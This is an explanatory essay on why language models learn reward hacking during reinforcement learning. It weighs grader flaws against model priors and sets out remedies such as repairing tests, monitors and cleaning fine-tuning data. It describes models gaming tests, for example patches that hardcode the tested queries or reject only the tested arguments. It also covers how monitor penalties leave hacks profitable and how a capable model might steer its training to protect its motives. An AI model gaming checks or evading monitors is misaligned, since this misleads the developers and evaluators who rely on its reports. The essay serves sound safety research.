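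When Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Combining three runs of the attacker gave clearer evidence that weak tests raise pass rates (p = 0.014), but Rajan describes the effect as modest. Most of the original gap came from how easy the tasks were to pass.

### Why rare exploits multiply

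Early in a run, while the policy has barely changed, the number of rewarded exploits to expect is roughly

expected exploits = N × f × b

Here N is the number of rollouts, f is the share of tasks with the flaw, and b is the baseline rate of the exploit on those tasks. This is close to what Lyu and colleagues call exposure, but it covers a whole stretch of training and assumes that every attempted exploit on a flawed task succeeds.

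Suppose a run has 51,200 rollouts, 10% of its tasks have the flaw, and the model tries the exploit in 0.01% of rollouts. The expected number of exploits is 0.51. Doubling the number of rollouts, the share of flawed tasks or the rate at which the model tries the exploit raises it to 1.02. If any of the three is zero, the expected number is also zero. Because the three are multiplied together, there is no way to calculate how many of the 0.51 exploits are due to the flaw alone.

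The ratio of exploits in two runs is easier to divide between the flaw and the prior. If the second run has the flaw in 40% of its tasks instead of 10%, and a baseline rate of 0.1% instead of 0.01%, it should produce 40 times as many exploits. The extra flaws account for a factor of 4 and the prior for a factor of 10, regardless of which change is counted first. A developer can reasonably say that the prior made the bigger difference.

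This stops working once exploits are so common that the chance of at least one approaches 100%, because the credit each change gets then depends on which is made first. The chance is about 40% in the first run and practically 100% in the second. Adding the extra flaws first raises it from 40% to 87%, a gain of 47 points. Raising the baseline rate first takes it to 99.4%, and the flaws then add only about half a point.

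The final hack rate has the same problem, since a model that already hacks in 90% of rollouts can't hack twice as often. Unlike SimHack, the formula also assumes a fixed baseline rate, which stops being true as soon as training starts reinforcing the exploit.

### Dividing 96 percentage points

The experiments of Khalifa and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B come close to a complete test of two causes. One is the flaw in Countdown-Code's grading. The other, which can be called priming, is fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers with about 1.2% hacks among them. The table shows how often the model hacked after RL:

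| | Without priming | With priming |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound grader** | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
| **Flawed grader** | About 0% | 96% |

The researchers did not train this model with a sound grader. It is reasonable to assume its hacking rate would have been zero if they had, because Qwen3-4B hardly ever hacked after training without its loophole.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. The flaw and priming each add nothing when introduced first and 96 points when introduced second, so each gets (0 + 96) / 2 = 48 points.

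The split is even only because hacking needed both causes. Any two causes that produce a result only together get equal shares, however different they are. A developer also can't use the shares to decide what to fix. Removing either the flaw or the hacks in the fine-tuning data would prevent all 96 points of hacking, not just the 48 assigned to each cause. The better choice depends on which fix takes fewer resources and is more reliable, and the calculation includes neither factor.

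The shares are very different for another model. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after RL alone, but only 19% after fine-tuning on a set with 5% hacks. If it would also have hacked 0% of the time under a sound grader, the flaw's share is (60 + 19) / 2 = 39.5 points and the fine-tuning's share is (0 − 41) / 2 = −20.5 points. Taken literally, the negative share means that training on data containing hacks reduced hacking. The honest examples in the data probably caused the reduction, and the two models trained on different sets, which makes it even harder to divide the blame. A share describes the effect of a whole treatment on one model in one environment, and may have the opposite sign for another model.

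### Lewontin on genes and environment

Biologists have argued over the same problem for decades. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article, criticises attempts to measure how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more.

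Geneticists tried to avoid this by dividing up the variation in a population instead of the trait itself. Lewontin objects that the result then depends on which genes and environments the population contains. If everyone lives in nearly the same environment, genes will seem to explain most of the differences, even if a new environment would change the trait completely. Similarly, nearly all the variation in hacking will seem to come from the models if a study tests many models under one flawed grader, and from the graders if it tests one model under many graders.

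*Diversity and its causes*, a later review of Lewontin's work, discusses which mixture of genes and environments such an analysis should use: an even mixture, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that occurred historically. Any general claim about reward hacking involves the same choice, since nobody can say what the standard mixture of models and graders would be.

Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction, which is a table or graph of how each genotype turns out in each environment. For reward hacking, this would show the hack rate of each starting model under each grader and recipe. Prime Intellect's prompt experiments provide a small part of such a table. Without a system prompt, the secret word took over after 64 steps in the one-billion-parameter Llama and 66 steps in the three-billion version. With a prompt permitting the model to optimise for any scoring pattern,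 the smaller model took only 51 steps, but the larger model had not hacked after 100.

Switching from the plain prompt seemed to speed up hacking in one model and delay it in the other. Averaging the effect over both models would hide this difference, and testing only the plain prompt would suggest that the choice between these models hardly matters. These figures may partly reflect chance, because RL runs vary a lot and Prime Intellect reports only one number for each condition.

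Lewontin says that dividing the variation between genes and environment gives a meaningful answer only if their effects add up, so that each has the same effect whatever the other is. Rare exploits meet this condition on a logarithmic scale, because taking the logarithm turns N × f × b into a sum, so the factors of 4 and 10 were easy to separate. The interaction appears when the outcome nears its limit.

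Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, thinks Lewontin went too far in calling the estimates useless. An estimate for a particular population is meaningful as long as readers treat it only as that. In the same way, a company that trains similar models in a stable set of environments could learn something from how much hack rates vary between its models, but it couldn't assume that the result would hold for its next set of environments.

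### Flaws that create priors

Freese adds that genes and environment are not independent, because people's inherited traits influence the environments they end up in. In RL, the environment also shapes the model. Yudelson and Ivanov found that models trained in flawed environments later hacked in new ones, so a model's prior in one run can result from a flaw in an earlier run.

The two factors in the two-by-two table are connected in this way, though the table doesn't show it. Khalifa and colleagues filtered o4-mini's answers with the same weak tests that later set the RL reward, so one flaw let hacks into the fine-tuning data and then rewarded them. The Shapley calculation counts priming as a separate cause, although better checking from the start would have prevented both the priming and the rewards for hacking.

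Hacking can't always be traced back to a flaw. o4-mini had its own tendency to cheat when stuck, and Qwen2.5-3B found its exploit without any examples. But saying that a model was prone to cheating is often an incomplete explanation, especially if the model had already gone through a lot of RL.

### Flaws that depend on who is looking

The measured share of flawed tasks, f, usually depends on the model as well as the environment, because a model has to search for the exploits and different models find different numbers of them. In November 2026, Rajan published an audit of SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark whose maintainers had just spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched a sample of 100 tasks for exploits, once with only what an agent would normally see and once with access to the tests.

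Rajan confirmed hacks on 23 of the 100 tasks. To count, a patch had to pass the benchmark's tests and fail an extra test that the reference solution passed. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two dangerous arguments used in the tests. Another 35 tasks had a passing patch that Rajan's checks could not classify, so the true number could be much higher.

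Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with the stronger Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled the hackable share on SWE-bench Verified. Even with the same attacker, the count depends on how long it searches and what its prompt contains. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, and 35 in at least one of them. When Rajan removed an excerpt of the correct fix from the attacker's prompt, the average hack rate dropped from 57.8% to 32.0%. A model in RL would not normally see that excerpt, so the lower rate may be more relevant to training.

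Other flaws don't show up in attacks. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways, and gave them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and no attack had found any of their five flaws. One of these graders checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the other values were missing.

There are two ways to define f. It can count every task whose grader would accept some wrong answer, but then it is probably close to 100% for ordinary test suites and of little use to a developer. It can instead count only the flaws that a particular attacker finds, in which case it already depends partly on a model. The second definition is more useful for predicting hacks, but the developer has to choose an attacker at least as capable as the model in training.

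Even a capable attacker's success rate shows what a grader permits, not what models usually do. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, the review confirmed only 12 as wrong. The attacker is prompted to cheat, whereas the baseline rate comes from models asked to solve the task.

### Selection acting on a prior

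The behavioral selection model is a framework for predicting an AI's motivations after training. It treats the AI's behaviour as the result of many patterns of computation inside the network. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Which patterns end up dominating depends on how well their behaviour scores and how likely they were at the start, much as a conclusion in Bayesian statistics depends on the evidence and the prior.

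A simplified version shows how the causes combine. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of hacking rather than working honestly by a fixed number m. After t updates,

odds = starting odds × m^t

The prior sets the starting odds, the flaw determines whether m is above 1, and the recipe affects both m and t. With starting odds of 1 to 999 and m = 1.1, hacking becomes as common as honest work after about 73 updates. Making the exploit 100 times rarer delays this to about 121 updates. Reducing m to 1.05 instead delays it to about 142, and at m = 1 it never happens. Real updates don't multiply the odds by a constant, but the example shows why we can learn more about the prior from a short run and more about the grader from a long one.

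The framework also predicts that a flawed reward disadvantages the motivation the developers wanted. A model motivated only to write correct code will earn less reward than one that also games mistaken tests. Several other motivations could earn the maximum reward. A model might care about reward itself, have a long-term goal that it can pursue only if developers deploy it, or have a collection of narrow habits that happen to cover all the training tasks. As with Geodesic's equally rewarded behaviours, the prior then helps determine which of these the model learns.

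A model's prior tendency to imitate pretraining text may fade with enough RL, but a bias toward simpler computations could persist because it comes from how networks learn. Proponents of the framework expect many current models to finish RL without using hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

One objection is that the order of events may matter more than the framework allows. A model might try a clumsy hack early in training, be penalised, and never attempt a subtler version that the grader would have rewarded. Averaging over training then gives the wrong prediction. Developers also test their models and retrain those that misbehave, which selects for behaviour that passes those tests as well as behaviour that earns reward.

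Reward can also change what a model believes instead of what it wants. After earning reward for hardcoded answers, a model might conclude that its developers want hardcoded answers. It would then hack as often in training as a model that wants reward, so the hack rate can't distinguish the two, even though the mistaken model might stop as soon as someone explained the mistake.

### Changing the reasons for a hack

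If the reward doesn't determine a model's motivations, developers could try to influence them directly, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes. The paper distinguishes action exploration (what a model tries during RL) from motivation exploration (why it tries it and how it sees itself while doing so). A model that exploits a flaw by accident because the environment confuses it gets the same reward as one that knows it is cheating, but the two may behave very differently later.

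Under the proposal, developers could change the training prompts, discard rollouts with unwanted reasoning, limit activity in the parts of the network associated with certain personalities, or let the model report a broken task. They could also use synthetic documents before RL to weaken the association between pursuing high scores and having bad motives. The post argues that RL would put less pressure on the model to get around these techniques because they don't have to stop it from earning reward.

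The post also gives reasons the techniques might fail. RL might teach a model to describe its motives favourably while something else drives its behaviour. The techniques might change only what the model says about itself, and its view of itself might have little effect on what it does. Discarding bad rollouts may not work either, since models fine-tuned on filtered data have still picked up the trait the filter was meant to remove. A sufficiently capable model could steer its own exploration to protect its existing motivations. According to the post, no experiment so far cleanly separates the effect of motivations from the effect of actions.

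*Steering RL Training* tested a related technique, inoculation prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with system prompts that encouraged or permitted the hack, then removed the prompts for testing. In some runs the model rarely hacked afterwards, but in others it had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most. These results are evidence against relying on inoculation prompting to prevent hacking, but the study did not measure whether the technique improved the model's motives.

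### Choosing what to fix

The best way to stop a hack may be to change something other than its main cause. Lewontin points out that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why doctors can treat inherited metabolic disorders. Likewise, fixing a test can stop a hack that came from a model's prior tendencies, and changing the fine-tuning data can stop one that depends on a flaw in the test.

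**Repairing the grader** is enough if the repair closes every exploit that the model would find during the run. The repairs also need checking. In one of Rajan's experiments, a language model wrote new tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result wrongly failed the reference solution. In a version without that check, an AI judge declared seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later produced tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training dataset and verified that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails. This is good evidence that developers can repair known flaws, but it doesn't show whether they can repair unknown ones.

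A monitor that penalises suspected hacks is a partial repair. Suppose a successful hack earns R, and the monitor catches a share c of hacks and subtracts P from the reward of each. The average hack then earns

R − c × P

so it still beats an ordinary failure unless P is greater than R / c. *Steering RL Training* used a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. With P = R, a monitor that misses one hack in ten leaves the average hack 0.1 × R ahead of a failed attempt. The researchers did see hacking break out in a run with a simulated 90%-accurate monitor, and recommend a penalty large enough to prevent this. However, a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags honest work.

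A monitor's effectiveness depends on more than its accuracy. One monitor that used the model's internal activations was only about 80% accurate during training, but the model didn't learn to hack in any of the runs where it was penalized based on that monitor's output. The researchers suggest that the monitor may have detected early signs of hacking as well as actual hacks.

Cleaning the training data is enough if the data made the exploit likely and the model would otherwise rarely try it. That was true of Qwen2.5-7B but not of Qwen2.5-3B. The developer also needs a better check than the one that let the hacks through. When Rajan audited 384 rewarded coding attempts from a public Nvidia dataset, AI reviewers judged nine to be wrong fixes. Seven of these were incomplete or broke something else, so they might teach a model carelessness more than cheating. In the other two tasks, the tests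 checked only unrelated changes, so a patch could pass without addressing the reported problem.

Changing the training recipe is enough if the run can finish before hacking becomes widespread. The developer can choose problems that the model can gradually learn to solve, or reorder the prompts. These changes take little effort and don't require knowing which flaw the model will exploit. But the grader's flaw and the model's tendency to hack remain, so hacking may appear if somebody extends the run or reuses the model elsewhere.

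Partial remedies can work much better together than separately. In the earlier run with 20.5 expected exploits, either repairing 90% of the flawed tasks or cutting the baseline rate by 90% alone would leave about two expected exploits and an 87% chance of at least one. A developer who tried only one remedy might conclude it had barely helped. Doing both would leave 0.2 expected exploits and reduce the chance of at least one to about 19%.
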